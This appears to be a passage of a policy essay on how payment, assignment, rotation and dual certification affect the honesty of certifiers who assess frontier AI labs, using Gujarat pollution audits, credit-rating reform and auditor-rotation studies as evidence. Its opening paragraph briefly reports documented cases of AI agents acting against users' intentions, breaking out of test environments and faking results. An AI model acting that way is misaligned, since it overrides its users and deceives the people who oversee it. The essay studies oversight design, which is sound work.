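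The last feature weakens the ordinary incentives for honesty the most. If a false pass had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading to a disaster, a lenient certifier would have only about a 2% chance of being exposed that way over 20 years. Smaller incidents give some earlier warning. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such incidents can expose a lenient certifier only if someone outside the lab learns of them and checks what the certifier had said.

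## Changing who pays and who appoints the certifier

A lab that chooses its certifier can drop a strict one, even if the law bans shareholdings and bonuses. Reformers often propose to "change who pays", but this involves three questions that can have different answers: whose money funds the work, who hands it to the certifier, and who picks the certifier. Drug companies, for example, supply most of the money for FDA reviews, but they pay it to the government and can't pick another reviewer.

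Suppose a state collects $10 million a year from each of five labs and puts the money in a public fund. Each lab still names its certifier, and the fund pays that certifier the $10 million. The lab can no longer haggle over the fee, delay payment or promise a bonus, but it can still replace a certifier that fails it. If the certifier had hoped to keep the contract for five years, V in the inequality V > d × L is $50 million, the same as if the lab had paid it directly.

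Now suppose each lab pays its certifier directly, but a public board picks the certifier and fixes the fee in advance. The lab can't replace a strict certifier or reward a lenient one with more work, so V is much smaller even though the lab still pays. Who picks the certifier therefore matters more than who pays, and funding certifiers through a levy changes little if the labs still pick them.

### The Gujarat experiment

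The best evidence on these reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors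 and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
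- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

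The next table covers all the pollutants. It gives the auditors' average understatement in standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary.

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Readings truly within the limit, six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

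In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms understated pollution for clients who could replace them, but reported more pollution, and were much more truthful, at plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless a plant had exceeded the limit many times over. The average drop also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the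 old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Honest audits therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. Similarly, a truthful report on a frontier lab could have little effect if no official has the power to act on bad findings.

### Which part of the reform worked

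The trial can't show which of the four parts made the auditors more truthful, because the plants got them as a package, with only the accuracy bonuses starting later. The bonuses probably helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the bonuses started. But the auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses, and the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

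Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned, plants could still have shopped for a lenient one. Assigned auditors on a low fee couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. Back-checks alone would have been weak, because an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have valued a reputation for leniency. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it.

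The trial assigned auditors at random and back-checked their work as well as changing who paid them, but people who cite it sometimes credit only the change in payment. Raji and colleagues, for example, summarise it as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool of government-distributed funding rather than by the audited firm. The pool also held money that the trial's researchers had raised for the study, so the trial didn't test whether a government could sustain such a fund or collect a levy from the plants.

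Conditions in Gujarat were also much easier than in frontier AI. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. An audit visit took about a day, and a college could repeat it with the same equipment. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

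### The Franken amendment

Three years before Duflo and colleagues published their results, the US Senate voted for central assignment in credit rating. Senator Al Franken had proposed it as an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The text, which the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints, covered structured products such as mortgage-backed securities. It would have worked like this:

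1. An issuer that wanted a first rating would have to ask a new Credit Rating Agency Board, and could not approach an agency itself.
2. The board would pick an agency that it had judged qualified for that type of product. It could use a lottery, a rota or another method, but it could not consider which agency the issuer preferred.
3. The agency could refuse the job if it explained why in writing. The SEC would publish these explanations every year.
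4. The issuer would pay the agency a reasonable fee.
5. At least once a year the board would evaluate each agency, partly by checking how the products it had rated performed. The board was to consider giving more work to agencies with better records.

Issuers would still have paid the agency, so the amendment would have changed only who chose it. Once issuers had the assigned rating, they could have bought others, but they would have had to disclose which ratings were assigned and which were purchased. An investor who saw an assigned A beside a purchased AAA would have had good reason to be suspicious.

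The SEC would have chosen the board's first members. Most would have had to represent investors, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member.

The final act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, was weaker. It gave the SEC two years to study the idea. After that the SEC was to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and to use Franken's version unless it found a better one. The act set no deadline for the rule.

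In May 2011, the SEC asked for public comments on questions including how many agencies the system would need, what would happen if one left the business, and whether investors would trust a rating from an agency that a board had picked. The three largest agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on structured products. The SEC's file of *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists meetings with S&P in May 2012 and with Franken and Senator Charles Schumer that July.

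SEC staff reported to Congress in December 2012, nearly five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC rule on conflicts of interest in structured ratings, and other ways of paying rating agencies. They recommended a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss the findings. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before the SEC decided. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never created the board. The U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* still contained the provision in May 2026.

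The industry remained opposed. The Structured Finance Association, a trade group, argued in a briefing (SFA 2021) that assignment would replace one conflict of interest with another, give the government too much control over the market, reduce competition and worsen agencies' service. It also objected that a quasi-government board would determine companies' cost of capital.

The last objection is overstated, because the board would have chosen the agency and not the rating. But an agency that is sure of getting work has less reason to do it well. Franken's answer was to send more work to accurate agencies, which is feasible for bonds because defaults eventually reveal mistakes. This would be much harder for AI, where a certifier could be wrong for years before any harm was visible. SFA is also right that a board can have conflicts of its own. Many investors can hold only highly rated bonds,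 so a board with an investor majority might not have wanted the strictest agencies.

No single document explains why the SEC dropped the idea. The act made this easy by letting the SEC study the proposal and then decide that a rule wasn't necessary. Legislators who want central assignment of AI certifiers would do better to write it into the law with a start date than to order a study.

### When investors pay

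Another way to remove the issuer's influence is to have the users of a rating pay for it, as they did until the 1970s. The evidence that this helps is reasonably good. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

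Xia (2014, *Journal of Financial Economics*) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes more informative, after Egan-Jones, which then sold its ratings to investors, began covering the same companies. Xia argues that S&P worried more about its reputation once it had a rival that issuers didn't pay. Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. But the result suggests that an investor-paid certifier can be a useful check on the others even if it never replaces them.

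Investors have conflicts of interest too, and the SEC raised several in its 2011 questions. A fund that may only buy bonds above a certain grade wants the bonds it likes to get that grade. An investor who has bet against a bond gains if an agency downgrades it. One large subscriber might supply much of an agency's revenue. Subscribers' interests may partly cancel out, since some want higher ratings and others want lower ones. But investor-paid agencies usually keep their ratings private, so outsiders are less likely to notice a bias. American life insurers pay for their private ratings themselves, and those ratings are still inflated.

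### Four ways to pay for AI certification

For frontier AI the main options are these.

| Option | Whose money | Who hands it over | Who picks the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays, with disclosure | The lab's | The lab | The lab |
| Industry levy with central assignment | The labs' | A public fund | A public board |
| Public funding | Taxpayers' | The government | The government |
| Customers pay | Customers' | Customers | Customers |

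Disclosure is the cheapest option and the closest to current law. A rule could require each lab to publish what it paid its certifier, what else it bought from that certifier, and which other certifiers it had approached or dropped in the past few years. The list of other certifiers would be the most useful part, because it would help show whether the lab had shopped around for a lenient one. But disclosure only works if somebody can act on it. An investor who distrusts a bond's rating can refuse to buy the bond, but a member of the public who distrusts a lab's certificate can't avoid the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic by switching to another chatbot.

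A levy with central assignment comes closest to the Gujarat design. Raji and colleagues argued for it in 2022, before any of the current state laws on AI certifiers existed. They saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditor choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They also wanted an audit oversight board, modelled on the body that Congress created to supervise company auditors after Enron collapsed. The board would monitor AI auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and write rules on their independence. The weakness of their proposal is that it treats central funding and assignment by a regulator as alternatives, although they have different effects. If a legislature could enact only one of them, it should have a regulator choose the auditor.

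If taxpayers paid instead, a lab could no longer threaten a certifier's income directly or by lobbying against the renewal of a levy. But a lab with political influence could still ask legislators to cut the certifiers' budget. Public funding also makes taxpayers cover a cost that the labs create and can easily afford. It may be most useful in the first years, when a government needs to build up a pool of certifiers before there is enough paid work to support them.

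Customers are the least promising payers. A bank that uses an AI model wants it to be reliable, but most of the people a misused model could kill would not be the lab's customers. Customers also benefit from early access to better models, and some of the largest, such as cloud companies, own shares in labs. Each customer would prefer that another paid for the certificate. If the customers who paid kept the results private so that others couldn't use them for free, the public wouldn't see them either. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have a stronger interest in an accurate verdict.

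### Public money in the Great American AI Act draft

A bill can provide public money without changing the certifier's incentives. For example, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal draft from June 2026, proposed to authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to approve the spending in a separate bill.

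The Center would have used this money to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), review their reports, run its own evaluations and write guidelines, among other jobs. None of it was set aside for the IVOs themselves. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to "retain" a licensed IVO. The draft has no clause on who assigns or pays the IVO, so in practice the developer would have chosen and paid its own certifier, as in the client-pays model.

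The accreditor, the Center, could have supplemented its tax funding with fees from IVOs and large developers, up to the cost of its work. Fees from developers would have resembled the FDA's, and a lab couldn't have avoided them by switching to another accreditor. Fees from IVOs would have been more of a problem, because the Center would have lost income whenever it revoked a licence, though Congress could have replaced that income.

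The Center and the IVO rules would have expired three years after the act became law unless Congress renewed them. A short trial makes sense for an untested system, but it would also have let the labs bargain over the terms of renewal just as the first certifiers were gaining experience.

Paying the certifiers as well might not have cost much more. If certification cost $10 million per lab each year, as in the earlier invented example, certifying five labs would cost $50 million, half of what Obernolte and Trahan proposed for the Center.

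### Assigning certifiers from a tiny pool

If four certifiers are qualified to assess frontier labs and one is lenient, a lab that can choose will pick the lenient one. Assigning certifiers at random cuts the chance of getting that one to 25%. The more important effect over time is that leniency no longer brings in extra work, so the other three have no reason to become lenient too.

Random assignment only works if there are several certifiers to draw from. Some will be ineligible for a particular lab because they own shares in it, have just hired its staff or lack the right experts. Suppose each certifier has a 30% chance of being ineligible, independently of the others. At least two would be eligible 92% of the time in a pool of four, 78% in a pool of three and 49% in a pool of two. When only one is left, the board has no choice, and that certifier knows nobody can replace it.

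A board may have few certifiers to choose from. OpenAI's first embedded assessors came from only four organisations, and a careful board would hesitate to send one of them, Goodfire, to OpenAI or Anthropic while Anthropic still held a stake in it.

A certifier also needs time to learn how a lab trains and tests its models, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could start work on the first visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly for auditors. A three-year assignment would spread that cost, provided the lab could not end it early and had no say in the certifier's next job.

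Few certifiers will be expert in biological weapons, hacking and deceptive models. The Franken amendment offers a partial solution, because its board would have judged agencies separately for each type of product. A board for AI could qualify certifiers by type of risk and draw a different certifier for each risk, making one of them responsible for the overall verdict. It could also copy the amendment's right to refuse a job, with the reasons published. A certifier without enough biologists could then decline honestly, and the public would notice if every certifier kept declining the same lab.

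Some work would require security clearance, such as comparing a model's answers with classified information on nuclear weapons. Only the federal government can grant clearance, which can take months. Illinois or California could therefore draw a certifier that isn't allowed to see the evidence. A board could ask certifiers to get their staff cleared before they join the pool, but this would shrink the pool further and let federal officials decide who is in it. It would be simpler to leave the classified tests to a federal agency and have the certifier check that the lab acted on the results.

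### A captured or politicised board

Central assignment moves the power to choose certifiers from the labs to one board, which makes the board worth capturing. Labs could lobby for friendly appointees or offer board members jobs. The Franken amendment would have let board members negotiate for jobs with rating agencies and issuers, as long as they disclosed the talks and stepped aside from decisions about the company involved. For a board that dealt with only five labs, a complete ban on job talks during members' terms would be safer, because a member who stepped aside from one lab's business would miss a fifth of the work and could still affect that lab's competitors.

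Politicians could also misuse the board. A government might send a hostile certifier to a lab that had criticised it and a lenient one to a lab whose owners had donated to its campaign. This is the most serious argument against central assignment, because under the current system a lab can at least replace a certifier that treats it unfairly.

A public lottery would remove much of this danger, since nobody can steer a fair draw. Someone would still have to decide who enters the pool, and a separate accreditor could do that under published criteria. A lab should be able to object to a certifier only for a specific reason, such as a competitor's stake in it, and both the objection and the ruling should be public. If a lab could strike out two of the four without giving a reason, it would again be doing much of the choosing.

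### Whether it would work for frontier AI

Central assignment would probably reduce capture more than any change in who pays the certifier, but it suits only some of the current schemes. It works only where audits are mandatory, which rules out California's voluntary scheme. The assigned certifier also needs a legal right of access to the model, because it can do little if the lab refuses to show it.

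Illinois will come closest to meeting both conditions when its compulsory audits begin in 2028. To meet them fully, the state would have to create an accreditor and amend the law so that a public draw assigns each lab an auditor for several years at a fixed fee. The fee must cover the cost of a thorough audit, or auditors will do careless work, as they did in Gujarat. The labs could keep paying the fee. A levy would be worth adding, mainly because it would stop a lab from paying late or disputing the bill, but the reform shouldn't wait for one.

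If Illinois has fewer than about four qualified auditors by then, a lottery would make little difference. The state could instead let each lab propose an auditor but require official approval before the lab dismisses or replaces one. This is weaker than assignment because the lab would still make the first choice, but it would stop the lab from threatening to dismiss an auditor on its own, which is the threat that matters most to an auditor already doing the work.

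Either version should include back-checks. The auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their readings, and there is no evidence that assignment would have made them honest without this check.

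## Rotation of certifiers and of their staff

Even when a lab chooses its own certifier, a rotation rule can limit how long the certifier, or its team leader, works for that lab. Nearly all the evidence on rotation comes from audits of company accounts.

### Familiarity, money and lost knowledge

One argument for rotation is that an auditor who deals with the same managers every year may come to trust them too much and repeat old checks out of habit. A newcomer can question the earlier work more freely because they did not approve it. An outgoing auditor also has a reason to be careful in the final year, because a successor will soon review that year's work, as Florio (2024) notes in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*. That review raises d in the inequality V > d × L.

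The other argument for rotation is that a fixed end date shrinks V, the value of the fees the certifier still expects from the lab. In the earlier invented example, where the expected loss from a false pass is $20 million, a certifier with five years of $10 million annual fees ahead of it gains from leniency, but one with a single year left does not. An end date therefore helps most late in the term. It would work from the first day only if the lab could neither cut the term short nor renew it.

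Opponents of rotation reply that an auditor's knowledge of the client is valuable. A new auditor needs time to learn how the company works and may miss serious errors in the meantime. An auditor that knows it must leave also has less reason to put effort into learning about the company.

Rotation also makes certifiers compete for new clients when they have to leave a lab, and a reputation for strictness could hurt their chances. Suppose a certifier's next contract is worth $50 million over five years. If a reputation for leniency raises its chance of winning the contract by more than 40 percentage points, the expected gain exceeds $20 million, and leniency pays even in the certifier's last months at the old lab.

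### Changing the partner or the firm

If an accounting firm changes only the lead partner, the senior person responsible for an audit, the client's managers no longer deal with someone they know, but the firm keeps the client and its fees, so V barely changes. The new partner may also hesitate to criticise a colleague's work. Changing the whole firm deals with both problems but loses much more knowledge of the client.

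The main rules are these.

| Rule | Who must leave | After | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Lead partner and review partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| EU audit regulation | Main audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit regulation | Audit firm | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |
| EU rating rules | Rating agency, for re-securitisations only | 4 years | As long as the contract lasted, up to 4 years |

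Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Under the accounting profession's earlier rule, lead partners could stay on a client's audit for seven years and return after two years away. The review partner is a second partner who checks the lead partner's work.

In 2014, the EU required listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate audit firms, mainly to address "the familiarity threat", according to Accountancy Europe (2022). Under the regulation, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, a member state may set a limit shorter than the default ten years. It may also let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it holds a public tender, or 24 if it hires two firms to audit jointly. In exceptional cases, a regulator can allow two more years.

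The EU requires both audit firms and their partners to rotate. The European Accounting Association's *Empirical evidence*, which discusses a similar pair of rules in Italy, warns that requiring both may give auditors even less reason to learn about a client.

The EU's 2013 rotation rule for credit rating agencies is much narrower. It covers only re-securitisations, securities built from slices of other securitised debt, like many of the CDOs that failed in the financial crisis. An agency may rate new re-securitisations of one originator's assets for no more than four years. Small agencies are exempt, and the limit doesn't apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the originator's re-securitisations. The European Commission had proposed a much wider rule in 2011. Banks have sold few re-securitisations since the crisis, so the rule offers little evidence on whether rotation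 makes ratings more accurate.

### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

Sarbanes-Oxley also required a study of firm rotation. The General Accounting Office concluded in 2003 that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and audit quality. It cited the cost of changing auditors and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge, as Lennox recounts in *Auditor tenure and rotation*. The office suggested waiting to see how the act's other reforms worked.

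In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, reopened the question of whether to require firm rotation. According to Florio, it received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the board from requiring it, and the board never formally proposed a rule.

The board therefore gave up because of opposition, not because firm rotation had failed in the United States, where no rule had ever required it. Companies and their auditors had an obvious reason to object, since they would have borne the costs, but their point about lost knowledge was serious.

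### Partner changes in China and the United States

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used data from China that included the profits companies had reported to their auditors before the audit. Outsiders normally see only the final accounts. The difference between the two profit figures is an audit adjustment, a correction that the company made because of the audit.

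Adjustments were more common in a departing partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the new partner's first year. This fits both halves of the familiarity argument, since the old partner seems to have fixed problems before leaving and the new one seems to have checked the accounts afresh. However, rotation may not always bring in a real outsider. According to an article from CUHK Business School, close ties between incoming and outgoing auditors raise doubts about how well the Chinese rule works.

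*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used American data and reached a different conclusion. The study drew on confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them required by the five-year limit. It compared each client with itself over time, using measures such as corrected accounts, suspicious accounting entries and problems that inspectors found in the audits.

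On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. One exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner. The sample probably wasn't too small to show an effect, because the tests could have detected quite small changes in the accounting entries. Gipper and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2021.

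However, in the first year after a change of partner, fees fell and audit hours rose. Both trends then reversed. At large clients, new partners appear to have "shadowed" the outgoing partner before taking over, so hours rose before the change instead of after it. This extra work may be one reason quality didn't fall.

The same records include 431 changes of audit firm. These were more disruptive, and inspectors were more likely to find a problem with the new firm's first audit. But the companies changed firms by choice or because of special circumstances, so the result may not apply to compulsory rotation.

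### Firm changes in Italy

Italy introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so it had to change firms after nine years.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, tested whether auditors became stricter in their third and last three-year term, when they could no longer hope for reappointment. They studied non-financial listed companies between 1985 and 2004, and judged strictness by how cautiously the companies reported their profits. Reporting was more cautious in the third term than in the first two, as the money argument predicts.

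A second Italian study reached the opposite conclusion about the policy. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of reported profits was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later. New auditors charged 16% less than normal in the first year while working 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year.

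Both studies found that audits were better late in the relationship than early. One attributes this to the approaching end date, and the other to what the auditor had learned. Both explanations could be true, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The rule covered all listed companies, so neither study could compare them with similar Italian companies that were free to keep their auditors.

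Other evidence suggests that inexperience matters. According to an earlier version of the study by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 58% of the penalties that Italy's stock market regulator imposed on audit partners between 1992 and 2004 concerned auditors in their first three-year term. The discounts are also a warning for AI, because a certifier that takes a loss to win a lab's business has to keep that business to earn the money back. This makes the certifier more dependent on the lab when it knows the lab least.

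### Why the results differ

Of the 128 studies that Florio reviewed, 43 were favourable to rotation, 41 were unfavourable, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed. But only 28 of the 80 studies of firm rotation took place where it was compulsory. Many others tested whether long relationships between auditors and clients go with better accounts, and treated the result as evidence about rotation.

That method can mislead. As IFAC, the international accountants' federation, explains, auditors tend to drop clients with aggressive accounting, and those clients often change auditors in search of a lenient one. Long relationships are therefore more often with honest companies, whose accounts would look better even if long service made auditors worse.

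Rotation may help more where other checks are weak. American auditors face frequent lawsuits and regular inspections, which may keep partners careful whether or not they are replaced after five years. On one widely used index of auditors' risk of being sued, the United States scores 15 and Italy 6.22. Certifiers of frontier AI will at first face few inspections and have no settled standards to meet, so rotation may help them more than the disappointing American results suggest.

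### Cooling-off periods for staff

Rotation limits how long people serve a client, while cooling-off periods limit how soon they can take a job there. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm during the year before the new audit began. The EU makes a main audit partner wait two years before taking a senior management post at a listed client.

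Credit analysts have inflated the ratings of their future employers, and AI certifiers could likewise favor labs they hope to join. A waiting period between assessing a lab and working there doesn't remove the prospect of a job, but it makes a deal with the lab less attractive and less certain. California's AB 1405 has no such period for auditors. The state should add one of at least 12 months, limited to labs that the person has assessed. Evaluators could still move to other labs, so fewer experts would avoid certification work for fear of harming their careers.

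Movement in the other direction is harder to restrict because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the labs. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both ways but accept that a long one might exclude too many people. They suggest that recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. For example, a former employee might help the team read a lab's training records but have no say in the verdict.

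This is a sensible compromise if the former employee never reviews their own work or that of close colleagues. However, the lead auditor could become a figurehead for a subcontractor who does all the important work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. They also want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal independence rules.

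### How a lab runs out of certifiers

Suppose three certifiers, A, B and C, are qualified to assess a frontier lab. Each may serve for three years and must then stay away for four, the gap the EU requires of audit firms. The lab uses A first, then B. The law also bars a certifier from assessing a lab it has recently advised.

| New term begins | Away after recent service | Eligible if none has advised the lab | Eligible if C has advised the lab |
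|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | None | A, B and C | A and B |
| Year 4 | A | B and C | B |
| Year 7 | A and B | C | None |

If C has advised the lab, the lab runs out of certifiers after six years, because A can't return until year 8. Even if C hasn't, it is the only candidate in year 7. The ban on advisory work also means that a firm waiting to assess a lab would have to refuse consulting work from it for years, without knowing whether it would win the contract.

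Longer terms leave more certifiers eligible at each change. If there are three certifiers, and each serves a lab for five years and then must wait four before returning, only the one that has just finished is unavailable. The lab would then have two candidates, or fewer if either has a conflict of interest. A regulator that found nobody eligible would probably waive the rotation rule, and a lab that expected a waiver could keep its favourite certifier.

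### The clash with multi-year audits

Short terms also conflict with the most thorough kind of AI audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the lab says. An audit at the second level takes months, and the auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. The third level, which is designed to detect most concealment, requires a lead auditor who stays for several years, monitors the lab continuously and can examine any system or decision.

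A certifier that has to leave after two years would barely have finished building that monitoring. The third level also calls for several accredited auditors at once. If a lab used all three qualified certifiers together, none would remain to replace them.

Longer terms greatly reduce the conflict. A five-year term allows a multi-year audit and still has an end date. The incoming certifier could work alongside the outgoing one for the last few months of the term, as new partners do at large American clients, and a transfer-of-file rule would give it the test results and open findings. The lab would pay two certifiers during the overlap, but this would be a much smaller problem than a gap in monitoring.

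### Whether it would work for frontier AI

Compulsory rotation of certifying firms is premature for frontier AI, because there are very few certifiers and an inexperienced replacement could miss more problems than a certifier familiar with the lab would overlook. In theory, though, the case for rotation is strong. A 2002 model by Gietzmann and Sen, which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite, supports firm rotation only in thin markets, where a few clients are very important to the auditor, and frontier AI fits that description well.

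A state should wait until it has about five qualified certifiers before requiring rotation, then set terms of around five years that the lab can't shorten or renew. If a public board already assigns certifiers for fixed terms, the state needs no separate rotation rule, because the board can avoid assigning the same certifier to the same lab twice in a row.

Rotating the lead person is worth requiring now, though it will probably achieve less. It costs little and keeps most of the certifier's knowledge, and the Chinese evidence suggests that it can prompt closer scrutiny. It doesn't change the certifier's income from the lab, so it can't replace central assignment. Small evaluators may struggle to comply. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had only about 15 to 20 staff, presumably few of whom could lead an audit of a frontier lab. A limit of four or five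 years, with a handover period, would give such groups time to train a successor.

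## Requiring two certifiers

Dual certification requires two separate certifiers to each judge the same thing. Unlike rotation, which gives a lab a fresh certifier only after the old one has left, it provides a second opinion immediately and keeps the first certifier's knowledge of the lab. It raises d in the inequality V > d × L, because a false pass by one certifier is easier to notice if the other fails the same system. How far d rises depends on who can block a certificate and how often the two certifiers make the same mistakes.

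### Who can block a certificate

There are several ways to involve a second certifier, and only the first in this table is dual certification in the full sense.

| Arrangement | What the extra certifier does | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate verdicts | Makes its own full assessment and reaches its own verdict | Either certifier |
| Joint verdict | Shares the work and signs a single report | Either certifier, by refusing to sign |
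| Review | Checks the first certifier's work | The first certifier; the reviewer only if the law gives it that power |
| Tie-breaker | Gives a third verdict if the first two disagree | Any two certifiers that agree |

A joint verdict keeps disagreements private, since the public sees only the report both firms signed. Review usually costs the least, but a reviewer who only reads the first certifier's papers can't find a problem that the first certifier never looked for. A tie-breaker stops one mistaken certifier from holding up a safe model, but it also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

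### How often both are wrong

Let p be the chance that a certifier wrongly passes a bad system. If two certifiers' errors are unrelated, the chance that both pass it is p². But certifiers often have similar training and see similar evidence, so their errors tend to coincide. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if a mistake by one certifier makes a mistake by the other no likelier, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The chance that both wrongly pass a bad system is then

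p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each certifier has a 30% chance (p) of passing a bad system and their errors are uncorrelated, both will pass it 9% of the time. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both will pass it 19.5% of the time. If ρ is 1, both will pass it 30% of the time, so the second certifier adds nothing.

A second certifier also creates another chance to fail a good system. The next table assumes that each certifier wrongly fails 10% of good systems.

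| Rule | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 30% | 10% |
| Both of two must pass it, ρ = 0 | 9% | 19% |
| Both of two must pass it, ρ = 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Any two of three, ρ = 0 | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any two of four, ρ = 0 | 34.8% | 0.4% |

The last two rows show what happens if a lab may try several certifiers and show the public any two passes. With three certifiers to try, more than twice as many bad systems pass as with only two. With four, more bad systems pass than with a single certifier that the lab couldn't choose. Using a third certifier to break ties gives the same 21.6% error rate as accepting any two passes out of three. The first two certifiers will disagree on 42% of bad systems, and the third will wrongly pass 30% of those, which adds 12.6 percentage points to the original 9%.

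All these certifiers are honest. But if a lab chooses and pays both certifiers, each has the same reason to be lenient, so p and ρ are likely to be higher.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since 1966. The two divide the work and sign one opinion. Denmark had a similar rule until 2005. According to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*, which compares the two, joint audits began in both countries in the 1930s as a way to make auditors more competent and independent. In the 1980s, large audit networks tried to get around the rule, which brought them into conflict with local auditors.

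Danes came to call second auditors who did little real work "lunch auditors", although H2A, the French audit regulator, reports that such cases were apparently not widespread. After a financial scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to make the second auditor optional. The share of listed companies using a single auditor was 68% in 2005 and 98% by 2019.

By dropping the second auditor, the companies showed that they didn't think it was worth the fee. Investors may still have lost protection, because a company that wants a lenient audit also has a reason to drop the second auditor.

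Researchers tested this more directly with data on non-financial listed companies in Denmark from 2002 to 2010. Companies with joint audits paid higher fees, but their accounts were no better when judged by abnormal accruals. These are accounting entries that are unusual for a company's level of business and can be a sign that managers have manipulated profits. This rough measure could miss a rare fraud, which is what a second auditor might be most useful for catching. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that joint audits are much better than audits by a single firm.

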